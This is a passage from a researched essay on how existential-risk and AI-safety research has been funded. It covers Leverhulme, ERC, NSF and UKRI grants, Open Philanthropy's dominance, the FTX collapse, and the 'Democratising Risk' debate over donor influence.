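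Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the grant would make this a field in which talented people could expect lasting careers. The grant's ten-year term was exceptionally long by the standards of FHI and CSER. Postdoctoral posts at CFI were still fixed-term, however, and he recognised that the centre would have to find more durable funding during the decade.

### After the ten years

The Leverhulme money was due to run out in the autumn of 2026, counting from the opening in October 2016. In September 2026 the University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invited individuals and companies to support CFI and named no other large funder. FHI had closed two years earlier, and the page listed only Imperial and Berkeley as partners. The research it advertised had spread further from existential risk, ranging from automated warfare and consciousness to feminist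 AI and how AI can worsen injustice.

Since November 2023, CFI has shared Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity with CSER and a third centre, on human-inspired AI. Such an institute can continue after a grant ends, but it does not by itself fund salaries.

The Leverhulme Trust remained interested in AI. In April 2025 it chose three more centres to receive up to £10 million each over ten years, including the Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025) says the centre's members will study how AI changes decisions, work, law and language. But the trust is reluctant to sustain established groups, so a university that wants to keep a Leverhulme centre after its ten-year grant ends should expect to need other funding.

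### Smaller Leverhulme grants

Leverhulme also supported individual academics whose projects touched on the field. In 2018 Keith Hyams, an associate professor of politics at Warwick, won a grant running until 2021 to study the governance of man-made global catastrophic risks. According to the University of Warwick's *PAIS researchers secure prestigious Leverhulme funding*, he and colleagues from chemistry, computer science and the life sciences would look for the political obstacles to controlling dangerous technologies, using nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI as cases. The project gave his research group a new direction without requiring a new centre.

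At Oxford the trust paid for a project on population ethics, organised by FHI and led by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theory ranks them by average well-being and another by total well-being, and mathematical results show that no theory can satisfy every principle that seems obviously right. The subject is important for judging how bad extinction would be, because that depends on whether the lives of people who would never be born count as a loss. But the website Population Ethics introduces the project through overpopulation, climate policy and health care, and does not mention extinction in its case for the work. The team included Bostrom and, at different times, Ord and SJ Beard, who later took the job at CSER.

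A more recent award went to a critic. The University of Bristol's *Leverhulme Grant* announcement describes Richard Pettigrew's three-year project on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. The project began in spring 2024. As Pettigrew presents the view, someone who could either cut the chance of extinction this century by one in a billion or save 1,000 lives for certain should choose the former, because it does more good on average. Pettigrew challenges this by asking how attitudes to risk should affect the choice. Someone who gives bad outcomes more weight than a simple average does may choose differently. An outside funder's support for testing a field's central argument is in some ways a better sign of academic acceptance than another grant to the field's supporters.

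### Milder words and famous names

One possible explanation for Cambridge's success is that the applicants learned to avoid the phrase "existential risk". Another is that the reputations of people like Rees persuaded funders to take a chance.

| Project | Funder | Leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A New Science of Existential Risk | European Research Council | Price, Rees, Bostrom, Dasgupta | Rejected in the final round |
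| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Price | $2.7 million, 2015 |
| Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Price and partners | Up to £10 million, 2015 |
| Salaries at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Isaac Newton Trust | Price | £668,145, 2018 |
| Anthropogenic Global Catastrophic Risk | Leverhulme Trust | Hyams | Project grant, 2018 |
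| A Science of Global Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Rees | $1.6 million, 2019 |

The titles are weak evidence for the first explanation. "A New Science of Existential Risk" failed and "A Science of Global Risk" succeeded six years later, but the second proposal went to a different funder, and by then CSER had a staff and a record. Reviewers at the European Research Council had also ranked the first proposal highly, even with "existential risk" in its title.

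The milder titles did not hide very much, and trustees who disliked the idea of existential risk would have noticed it. The summary of the 2015 Templeton project names the centre in full and ends with the hope of reducing the risk "of our species being wiped out by its own technological success". The Newton Trust gave its grant to a body with "Existential Risk" in its name.

Reputation is a better-supported explanation. CSER had Stephen Hawking among its advisers before it had a research team. Rees had won the Templeton Prize in 2011, so the Templeton foundations knew him well. Ó hÉigeartaigh said "initial reputational resources" were part of the reason CSER's first grants leaned so heavily towards philosophy and social science. Yet the failed European bid had the most distinguished list of leaders in the table, and Hyams won his grant without a famous sponsor. Well-known names were not enough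 to win funding, but they probably got CSER a hearing and may have counted for more with a foundation's trustees than with a panel of specialists.

The type of funder explains the pattern at least as well. A research council depends on academic reviewers, few of whom are likely to support a subject outside the usual disciplines. Leverhulme had asked for work that was risky, crossed disciplines and had no equivalent anywhere. CSER described its own subject as "comparatively neglected in academia", which is a drawback when applying to a research council but an advantage when applying to Leverhulme. Timing also helped, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and Musk had given his $10 million in January 2015, so the long-term dangers of AI were no longer an obscure concern when Leverhulme's trustees met that autumn.

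The wording did affect what people then had to study. The 2019 project defined global risks as those that no single region or industry can contain, which includes many risks that could never threaten humanity's survival. The Templeton foundation lists papers on the effects of population change and on the use of AI in farming among the project's results.

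## Public research grants since 2015

In June 2015 the European Research Council (ERC) announced that it would give Bostrom about €2 million to study how people should make decisions about technologies that might cause a catastrophe. This grant is the clearest case of a research council paying for existential-risk work. The ERC had rejected a bid from Bostrom and CSER's founders two years earlier.

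Research Professional News (2015) reported that the ERC funded 34 of 525 proposals in the social sciences and humanities in that round, or 6.5 per cent, a lower rate than in the natural sciences. Bostrom's award was an Advanced Grant. According to CORDIS's *ERC Advanced Grant*, these grants support established research leaders with a recognised record and normally pay at most €2.5 million over five years. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a copy of the EU's public data, lists a sum of €2,066,976 and planned dates of October 2015 to September 2020. That is about £300,000 a year at the exchange rate of the time, 1.5 times what the Martin School's first grant had paid annually. The final report covers a period that ended in March 2021, so FHI probably had a six-month extension.

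### The trouble with precaution

The precautionary principle is roughly that people should guard against a serious threat even before scientists have proved it is real. Bostrom's team wanted to supplement or replace the principle, and the project's objective on CORDIS gives two reasons.

The precautionary principle recommends caution until research has settled the uncertainty, but sometimes the research is itself dangerous. In some gain-of-function experiments, biologists hoping to prevent a pandemic make a virus spread more easily to learn how great a threat it could become. An accident during this work could start a pandemic.

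The other reason is that many decisions depend more on ethics than on science. Suppose a new technology will cause £1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Economists usually discount future costs, counting them for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, avoiding that damage is worth £137 billion today. At 4 per cent it is worth £392 million, about 350 times less. Even if scientists could measure the damage perfectly, people would still disagree about whether to go ahead with the technology.

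The team planned to deal with moral disagreement using ideas from voting theory. Roughly, each moral theory gets a vote, weighted by its plausibility. The team would combine this with ways of handling gaps in factual knowledge. One such gap is the "anthropic shadow", a bias that arises because nobody survives to record a catastrophe that kills everyone, so history can make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. The researchers would then work through three cases: geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), biotechnology with both good and harmful uses, and artificial intelligence.

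### What FHI produced

CORDIS lists 14 publications for the Uncertainty and Precaution project. Judging by their titles and the project's reports, five are about AI, three about the risks of biological research, and three about catastrophe or extinction in general. The others are about moral enhancement and the theory of rational belief and choice.

The best-known paper is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". According to Sandberg's summary, it argues that there may be a level of technology at which civilisations almost certainly suffer devastation unless they achieve the right kind of global coordination. In another paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance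 of surviving the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed would be about one in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, and FHI's work on anthropic shadow was partly an attempt to address it.

These are substantial results, but the project had promised a framework for making decisions. FHI still described that framework as future work in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021. The report also describes a mid-2020 workshop as upcoming, so FHI evidently wrote parts of it early and may have done more by the end. Still, none of the 14 titles suggests a general replacement for the precautionary principle.

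The project also moved away from the environment. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015) gave the project's subtitle as "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". Two months later, the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) gave it as "Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". By the final report, the team had replaced geoengineering, its one plainly environmental case, with information hazards. These are risks from true information that could do harm if it spread, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

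The word "Environmental" may have helped Bostrom's bid. The ERC divided the round among 25 panels, including six for the social sciences and humanities, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grant Panel 2014* (2015). Bostrom won through the panel for environment, space and population, which also chose projects on bicycle traffic and on complicated families. Two other philosophers, Nancy Cartwright and Seumas Miller, won through the panel that handled literature and music. Bostrom's topic fit an environmental panel, since the precautionary principle is widely used in environmental law, and nothing suggests that he misled anyone. But the panel approved a study of precaution, which is weaker evidence of support for the field than approval of "A New Science of Existential Risk" would have been.

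### The problem with counting keywords

Anyone can search for research grants in public databases. CORDIS covers EU projects, and Gateway to Research covers UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a database of its awards since 1989, which people can search by title and abstract, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*. One possible measure of public support is the number of grants that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

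Counting grants by searching for these phrases would miss many relevant grants and include many irrelevant ones. Neither phrase appears in the stated objective of Bostrom's grant, and "existential risk" appears only in the later progress report, so a search would find the field's main public grant only if it covered progress reports. Many writers also use "existential risk" for a threat to a company, an industry or one person's life. Someone would have to read every result to exclude the irrelevant ones, and the count would still omit grants whose applicants used other words.

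A search for "existential risk" would also miss the clearest American example, a study of what the public thinks about human extinction and global catastrophic risks, which NSF is funding from May 2025 to April 2028. The Oregon Research Institute's project page, *The End of the World*, describes national surveys, experiments with different warning messages, focus groups and interviews. The researchers want to know how far people think governments should act, and what other problems they would neglect in order to do so. They also suspect that some people are indifferent to extinction or would even welcome it. The institute calls this the first systematic study of the issue.

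A research council funded a project with "Human Extinction" in its title, which is a good sign for the field. But the project is a study of public opinion, and psychologists who study opinion already have journals, methods and reviewers. The institute is also outside the universities, so the grant does little for academic posts.

### Heidelberg's centre for the apocalypse

The largest public grants obviously connected to the end of the world have gone to the Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS) at Heidelberg. Germany's research ministry gave it about €9 million for its first four years, according to Heidelberg University's *Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies* (2021). After a favourable review, the ministry approved about €7.6 million more to fund it until spring 2029 (Heidelberg University's *Funding Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies* (2025)). The rules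 allow the funding to be renewed once more, for four years. The total so far is eight times Bostrom's ERC grant.

Very little of this is existential-risk research. The founding directors of CAPAS were a scholar of Romance languages and an archaeologist, and the centre studies how people in different cultures have imagined or lived through the end of their world. Its theme for 2025/26 was "biopolitics", or how political power shapes life and survival. Since 2025 it has organised its research around "apocalyptic experience", which includes disasters that befall small groups and individuals. Someone who wants to prevent extinction might learn from the centre's historians how societies respond to collapse, but the centre's purpose is not to reduce the risk of extinction.

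The money also came from a ministry programme for the humanities, so a search of the German research council's awards could miss it. Like FHI, the centre offers mainly temporary jobs. It invites about ten researchers a year, often including artists and activists, for stays of up to twelve months.

### Single hazards and severe uncertainty

Research councils spend far more on individual dangers than on existential risk as a whole. Epidemiologists, volcanologists and the climate scientists who model nuclear winter all work in established fields, and few of them need to mention "existential risk" to justify their work. One past NSF call on extreme events offered about $20 million for 10 to 20 projects, nearly nine times as much as the ERC gave FHI.

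Philosophers have also won public money for questions very close to Bostrom's. *Previous Grants*, a list from a philosophy centre at the London School of Economics, includes "Managing Severe Uncertainty", led by Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg. Severe uncertainty means having to choose without reliable probabilities. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which had turned CSER down in 2013, funded the project. Bradley also had a grant from the Natural Environment Research Council on tsunami risk in the western Indian Ocean. He and Frigg held another, on decisions about catastrophe insurance, from the Lighthill Risk Network, which an FHI research associate had started.

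The EU has funded similar work elsewhere, including two projects whose justification did not depend on human extinction. CORDIS describes one as a philosophical analysis of when precaution is rational for a person or a community and when it is ethically required. The other, described in CORDIS's *Deep uncertainties in bioethics*, applies theories of choice under uncertainty to genetic research, preventive medicine and decisions about having children.

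Whether to count such grants depends on the purpose of the count. A count meant to show how well governments protect humanity would include a vaccine programme, which may reduce existential risk more than a philosophy paper does, even if its leaders don't describe it in those terms. But most hazard research is about events no larger than a tsunami in the Indian Ocean, which cannot end civilisation. Grants for single hazards also seldom pay anyone to compare dangers or study how several might combine. The clearest examples of councils supporting existential-risk research as a subject are the award to FHI and the American opinion study, which come to €2 million plus whatever NSF is paying for the surveys.

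### One university's list

The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, which covers the arts, humanities and social sciences, lists two grants at CSER. Charlotte Hammer has funding from the Academy of Medical Sciences to study outbreaks of dangerous diseases where societies and ecosystems are under strain. Constantin Arnscheidt has a grant from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, for a preliminary study of how unsurvivable humid heat could set off wider catastrophes. Each project starts from a single hazard, and neither funder is a research council.

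Cambridge's centre for human-inspired AI, which belongs to the same institute as CSER, does better at winning public grants. One of its researchers has an ERC grant to study how people understand and produce meaningful language. Another has UKRI funding for a project on how humans inspire AI for the life sciences.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the university calls the list a sample and invites academics to ask for missing grants to be added. If the list included a random half of all grants and CSER held two from research councils, there would be a one in four chance that neither appeared. The list is better evidence of the kinds of work that councils will fund. Alongside the AI projects, it includes an ERC grant for research on early writing systems and a British research council grant for work on the stone tools of early humans. Both subjects are remote from everyday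 concerns, but archaeologists and classicists recognise them as part of their fields.

### Why research councils have paid so little

The shortage of grants has at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once. A full record of the field's applications, including unsuccessful ones, would help to distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What the applications would show |
|---|---|
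| Panels favour established disciplines | Bids fail in ordinary panels but do as well as other bids in interdisciplinary schemes |
| Applicants lack a track record | Senior researchers with long publication lists succeed much more often than newcomers |
| Few people apply | The success rate is normal, but there are very few bids |
| Donors made applying unnecessary | Bids fall when donations rise, and recover when donations dry up |
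| Reviewers think the research is weak | Scores are low in every kind of panel, even for senior applicants |

UKRI has treated the first problem as real. Its *Awarded projects from round 1 of the Cross research council responsive mode* (2024) describes a £65 million pilot scheme, run over two rounds, for interdisciplinary ideas that might not fit within any one research council. If existential-risk researchers applied to it and did much better than they had elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that the ordinary panels put them at a disadvantage. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord proposed a more direct solution to Parliament, an Extreme Risks Research Unit inside UKRI that would both produce and commission research. Scholars in the field would no longer have to persuade a panel of philosophers or geographers that their subject belonged there.

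The lack of a track record was a serious handicap in the early years, and Bostrom's success came soon after a bestseller had made him much better known. It is a weaker explanation for later years, because FHI had been publishing for 15 years by 2020 and the ERC also has grants for people at earlier stages of their careers.

The number of bids alone could explain much of the field's record. At the 6.5 per cent success rate of Bostrom's round, ten bids of average quality would all fail about half the time, and thirty about one time in seven. A centre that had applied ten times and won nothing would therefore have no reason to suspect prejudice. The few publicly known bids make the field look unusually successful, with one win and one near miss at the ERC, but people tend to talk about the bids that did well.

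The timing of FHI's funding fits the idea that donors made bidding for public grants unnecessary. FHI won the ERC grant in 2015, before Open Philanthropy made its first large gift in 2017, and its researchers had complained for years about having to chase academic money. Once they had a donor who would let them choose their own topics, writing a long proposal with a small chance of success was a poor use of time. But from 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising new funds, so a lack of later bids would not show what its researchers wanted. CSER at Cambridge is a better test, because it applied to research councils before it had any large grants and its leaders worried about money almost continuously. If CSER went on applying after 2015 and kept losing, donors are not the main reason for the lack of public grants.

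One possible explanation is that reviewers found the work poor, though the high rankings that CSER reported for its two early bids count against this. Reviewers' comments would be the best evidence, because they would show whether, for example, a panel thought a project belonged to another discipline or thought its probabilities were guesses. Councils publish the grants they make, but rejected applicants have little reason to publish their reviews.

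My own reading aside, the figures favour the explanation about bids.

### Public money for AI safety

Within the field, public money is easiest to find for artificial intelligence, and most of it supports computer science. The University of Oxford announced that Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist there, had won her second ERC Advanced Grant for work towards "provably robust" AI. In this research, a robust system gives the same answer when someone alters its input slightly. For instance, a few marks on a stop sign should not make a driverless car read it as a speed limit. A proof of robustness covers every alteration within some limit, including untested ones. Such work could make very powerful systems safer, but it is just as useful for ordinary ones, and researchers can do it without any view about extinction.

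NSF's main programme of this type was unusual in that an effective-altruist funder helped pay for it. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency's computing directorate ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Its deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Someone counting NSF awards would naturally class these as mainstream grants, since they passed through a public agency's selection process. The programme shows that such a donor can work through a research council, and its mixed funding makes a rise in public spending on AI safety harder to interpret.

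Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council is giving the University of York £8.05 million to train doctoral students in safe AI from January 2024 to September 2032. That is about £920,000 a year, three times the annual value of Bostrom's ERC grant. Some of the people involved are interested in existential risk. The university's record of the project includes two talks on the subject in May 2026 by the philosopher Tom Stoneham, one of them called "Existential Risk as an Ethical Problem". The talks are a modest contribution to the field from an £8 million grant, and doctoral places last only a few years, but a student who wanted to study extinction as a philosophical problem would have someone there to discuss it with.

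## Effective-altruist money since 2015 and the dispute over its influence

In March 2017, FHI still got most of its income from academic grants. It was raising and spending about £1 million a year, according to *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's explanation of its first large grant to FHI. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered FHI up to £13.4 million over three years. No mainstream funder ever gave the institute a comparable sum. Its new dependence on one foundation became part of a wider argument about whether a few donors were deciding what scholars of existential risk could safely say.

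### Musk's gift and the 2015 competition

The change began with AI, when the Future of Life Institute used Musk's $10 million to hold an open competition for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In July 2015 it announced about $7 million for 37 projects, chosen from about 300 applications. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million so that the institute could fund more projects. FHI researchers won $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. That was about £1.2 million at the time, nearly as much as the Martin School's first grant had provided over six years.

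Outside experts judged the bids, much as they would for a research council, but the donor had chosen the subject. FHI could spend the money on AI but not on its other interests. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat 2015 as a turning point for philanthropy on extreme AI risks because the new money far exceeded everything earlier donors had given.

### A reserve, then a much larger institute

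Open Philanthropy granted FHI £1,620,452 in 2017. FHI planned to add £1 million of this to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Academic grants are large, irregular and hard to predict. With a year's income in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a pending application. It could also promise to keep paying existing staff if one grant ended before the next began. Covering a six-month gap for a researcher who costs £75,000 a year would take £37,500 from the reserve.

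Open Philanthropy also had doubts about FHI. Junior researchers worked without much guidance from senior ones. Much of FHI's influence came from Bostrom, whose own work was already funded, so extra money might achieve proportionately less. Open Philanthropy also thought FHI's expertise in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, though it expected new hires to help.

The 2018 award was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a series of awards of up to £13,428,434 for work on AI, pandemics and "macrostrategy", the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts funded a training programme for young researchers and the hiring and retention of staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Sandberg reports that this was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever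 received. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was running out of room for desks.

Sandberg puts the two grants at £1.6 million and £13.3 million, together 3.4 times the £4.4 million he lists for FHI's first decade. But the £13.3 million is the most FHI could have received from the 2018 grant. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of it, or roughly £9.4 million, and the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring. Counting only committed money, the two grants were about two and a half times the earlier total.

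Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling $20.4 million. The table shows them alongside the institute's other large grants since 2015, with amounts converted to pounds at approximate rates.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, eight grants | £15.7 million | 78% |
| Leverhulme Trust, through the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (estimate) | £1.7 million | 8% |
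| European Research Council | £1.5 million | 7% |
| Future of Life Institute | £1.2 million | 6% |

The Leverhulme figure is a rough guess, made by dividing that centre's money by its planned posts. The table leaves out individual donors and shows awards rather than FHI's spending, and a large part of the 2018 grant was never spent. Even so, one effective-altruist funder awarded more than three-quarters of the money, after a decade in which such funders had provided none of the large sums.

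### What the money did not buy

Sandberg describes the new funding as generous and unrestricted, and says it let FHI expand in the ways its members thought most useful. This was truer of the 2017 grant than of the 2018 one, which paid for named programmes, though FHI wanted to run them. FHI's researchers no longer had to study insurance models or human enhancement to bring in funding.

The grants created no permanent posts, and the new doctoral scholarships lasted only as long as a degree. An endowment of £13.4 million paying out 4 per cent a year would have funded seven researchers indefinitely at £75,000 a year each, while the same sum spread over three years could pay for about sixty.

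Growth also meant the reserve would not last as long. In 2017, £1.3 million would have covered more than a year of FHI's spending. If 40 staff cost £75,000 each, the same sum would have lasted a little over five months. FHI still could not hire anyone without the Faculty of Philosophy, however much money its donors offered.

### Ways around the university payroll

Some donors gave to charities that would spend the money on a university group's behalf. The best known is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), founded in California in 2017. A research group tells BERI what it needs, and BERI hires an assistant, pays a contractor or buys equipment for it. The group gets help quickly because the university doesn't have to approve a post or process the money. But the assistant works for BERI and does not get an academic job.

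The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew out of BERI and began in 2019 with about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn. It now advises him and a few other donors. The fund asks several advisers to estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant organisation. Software then simulates giving out the budget a little at a time, sending each adviser's next dollar wherever that adviser thinks it would do most good. The donors review the results and make the final decisions. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one adviser is enthusiastic about, even if the others are not. An unorthodox scholar should therefore do better there than with a committee that has to agree, although the donors still choose the advisers.

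Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records that Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave BERI $17,000 for FHI's AI governance centre in the fund's first round of 2021. Open Philanthropy similarly gave $400,000 towards FHI's administrative costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several effective-altruist organisations.

These arrangements make a group's dependence on donors harder to measure. If BERI employs two of a group's twelve workers, for example, their salaries may not appear in the university's accounts, but both people may lose their jobs when BERI's donors stop giving.

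### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 the field seemed to gain a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had co-written a report for FHI in 2014 and later investigated both of Open Philanthropy's large grants to the institute.

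The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Academics still waiting for promised grants were now unlikely to receive them. Those who already had the money could not safely spend it, because American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company recover some payments made in the two years before it failed. The fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. Universities that had already given researchers contracts still owed the salaries, and had to find the money elsewhere or start redundancy procedures.

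Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply for help. This limited the damage but made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, its other large donor.

### Where the money came from by 2026

Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks by December of that year. Some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. FHI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, but its eight grants equal only about 6 per cent of the total. One grant of $55 million, to set up a centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, was 2.7 times as large as all FHI's grants together.

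The AI total had reached $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. They write that this money let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, including training courses, conferences and new organisations.

Open Philanthropy has tried to bring in other donors. By late 2024 it was advising more than 20 philanthropists besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and in the preceding year these donors had given tens of millions of dollars to organisations working on catastrophic risks. How much this reduced the field's dependence on the couple is uncertain. One critic estimated that they still supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. A senior Open Philanthropy employee rejected the figure, particularly for AI policy.

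The growth of AI companies has created new fortunes, but some of the profits belong to existing donors. Tallinn led the first large investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Their shares may let them give much more, but do not increase the number of people deciding what to fund. FTX also bought a stake in Anthropic that might have paid for a great deal of research, but its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

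There is little sign yet that wealth from AI companies has paid for lasting university posts. Recent university grants from the established donors have also gone to other things. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power for AI safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a Cornell University lab $170,000 in 2025, enough to employ one researcher for about two years. AI companies have mostly affected academic careers by hiring researchers. Campos and Schiff observe that only the largest companies could afford the computers needed for leading research, and that these companies could also offer extremely high wages.

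### The charge in "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they published their paper in December 2021. Most of it is about method. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk, and that it combines three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism** holds that it would be good for people to use technology to become, or create, beings with longer and richer lives than ours.
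- **Total utilitarianism** holds that people should produce as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence.
- **Strong longtermism** holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the very distant future.

Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet Cremer and Kemp think the beliefs are built into the field's central definition. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. Under his definition, another billion years of humanity living fairly and sustainably without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

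Cremer and Kemp also argued that the approach affects policy, because its supporters tend to recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and to dismiss simply stopping a dangerous technology as unrealistic. They wanted researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, and to put their policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

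The paper says that billionaires and millionaires disproportionately support the field, and that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders". The more serious accusation is in an accompanying online post, Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Taken together, the paper and the post make an argument in four steps:

1. A few donors pay for much of the field.
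2. Scholars fear that these donors will stop funding people who criticise the donors' views.
3. Scholars therefore tone down their criticism or keep it to themselves.
4. As a result, the approach that donors favour prevails for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### What Cremer and Kemp reported

Cremer and Kemp's claim about donors is sound. They present their figures as indicative rather than complete, but Open Philanthropy's share of FHI's grants supports them, and the later collapse of FTX strengthened their case.

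Cremer and Kemp's evidence that scholars fear offending funders comes from their own experience. They wrote 28 versions of the paper and showed it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told them privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer says that these reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process.

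"We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote. In the discussion that followed, Cremer said that the senior scholars had offered no convincing evidence for the concerns and that dealings with people at Open Philanthropy had suggested the opposite. Cremer worried mainly that people with power over junior researchers' jobs believed in the threat and acted on it.

To protect the reviewers' privacy, Cremer did not name them, so nobody else can check what they said or how hard they tried to stop the paper. A warning that publication might harm the authors could have been a threat or a worried friend's well-meant advice. Harsh comments on the argument are easier to explain, since the authors had deliberately approached people likely to disagree.

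The online discussion provides some independent evidence that others were afraid. One commenter claimed to be writing anonymously because open disagreement would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant from an effective-altruist organisation. Another argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong arguments that could do harm, but did not think anyone should lose funding over the paper. Several others objected strongly. The exchange is not evidence of how funders behave, but a junior researcher who read it could reasonably have become more cautious.

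Cremer also says that many effective altruists privately thanked the two authors for writing what they themselves would not have dared to write, and that some had reached similar conclusions but did not want their names connected with them. If her account is accurate, some people kept criticism to themselves, but it doesn't show how many, or whether they feared funders, employers or friends.

### Did donors make one approach prevail?

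Cremer and Kemp point out that two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues that proposed a different way of thinking about such risks had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and one reason is that Bostrom's papers are older. Adjusted for age, his papers received about 39 citations each per year and Liu's received eight. The gap is still large, but it falls from 44 times to about five.

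The dates are also evidence against the idea that donors created this dominance. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed and 15 years before Open Philanthropy's first large grant to it. He and his colleagues founded much of the field, so later scholars cited them. Donors may still have helped the approach stay dominant by paying more people to work on it.

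The best evidence that shared beliefs mattered is Open Philanthropy's account of its 2017 grant, which lists researchers with "values aligned with effective altruism" among FHI's strengths. Rewarding agreement is different from punishing criticism, and a foundation with a mission will naturally look for people who share it. But when two equally good applicants compete for one grant, preferring the one who agrees hurts the other as much as penalizing them for criticism would.

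Effective altruists do disagree about important questions, however. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics thought the grant had sped up the development of dangerous technology. Its defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more influence over safety at OpenAI. This dispute was about how to reduce the risks of AI, so it does not answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint that too few people questioned the underlying values.

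### How funders and others replied

Several funders responded within days. Beckstead wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A senior figure at Open Philanthropy agreed, welcomed the paper's publication, and wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the foundation. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas, and the head of another fund made a similar offer.

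These statements make it very unlikely that the funders had a deliberate policy of punishing critics, since denying one publicly would have been foolish if applicants could later produce evidence of it. But a grant-maker can sincerely promise to be fair and still find an argument weak because they dislike its conclusion. As one participant observed, it is hard to separate judging the quality of research from disagreeing with its findings.

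Open Philanthropy's staff have also explained that they turn down most of the opportunities they consider for many reasons, such as an idea suiting another donor better or the team having other priorities that quarter. They say most guesses by outsiders about particular refusals are wrong, and that they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamental points. A critic who fails to get a grant therefore can't assume that the criticism was the cause. For the same reason, outsiders would find it very hard to detect a bias if there were one.

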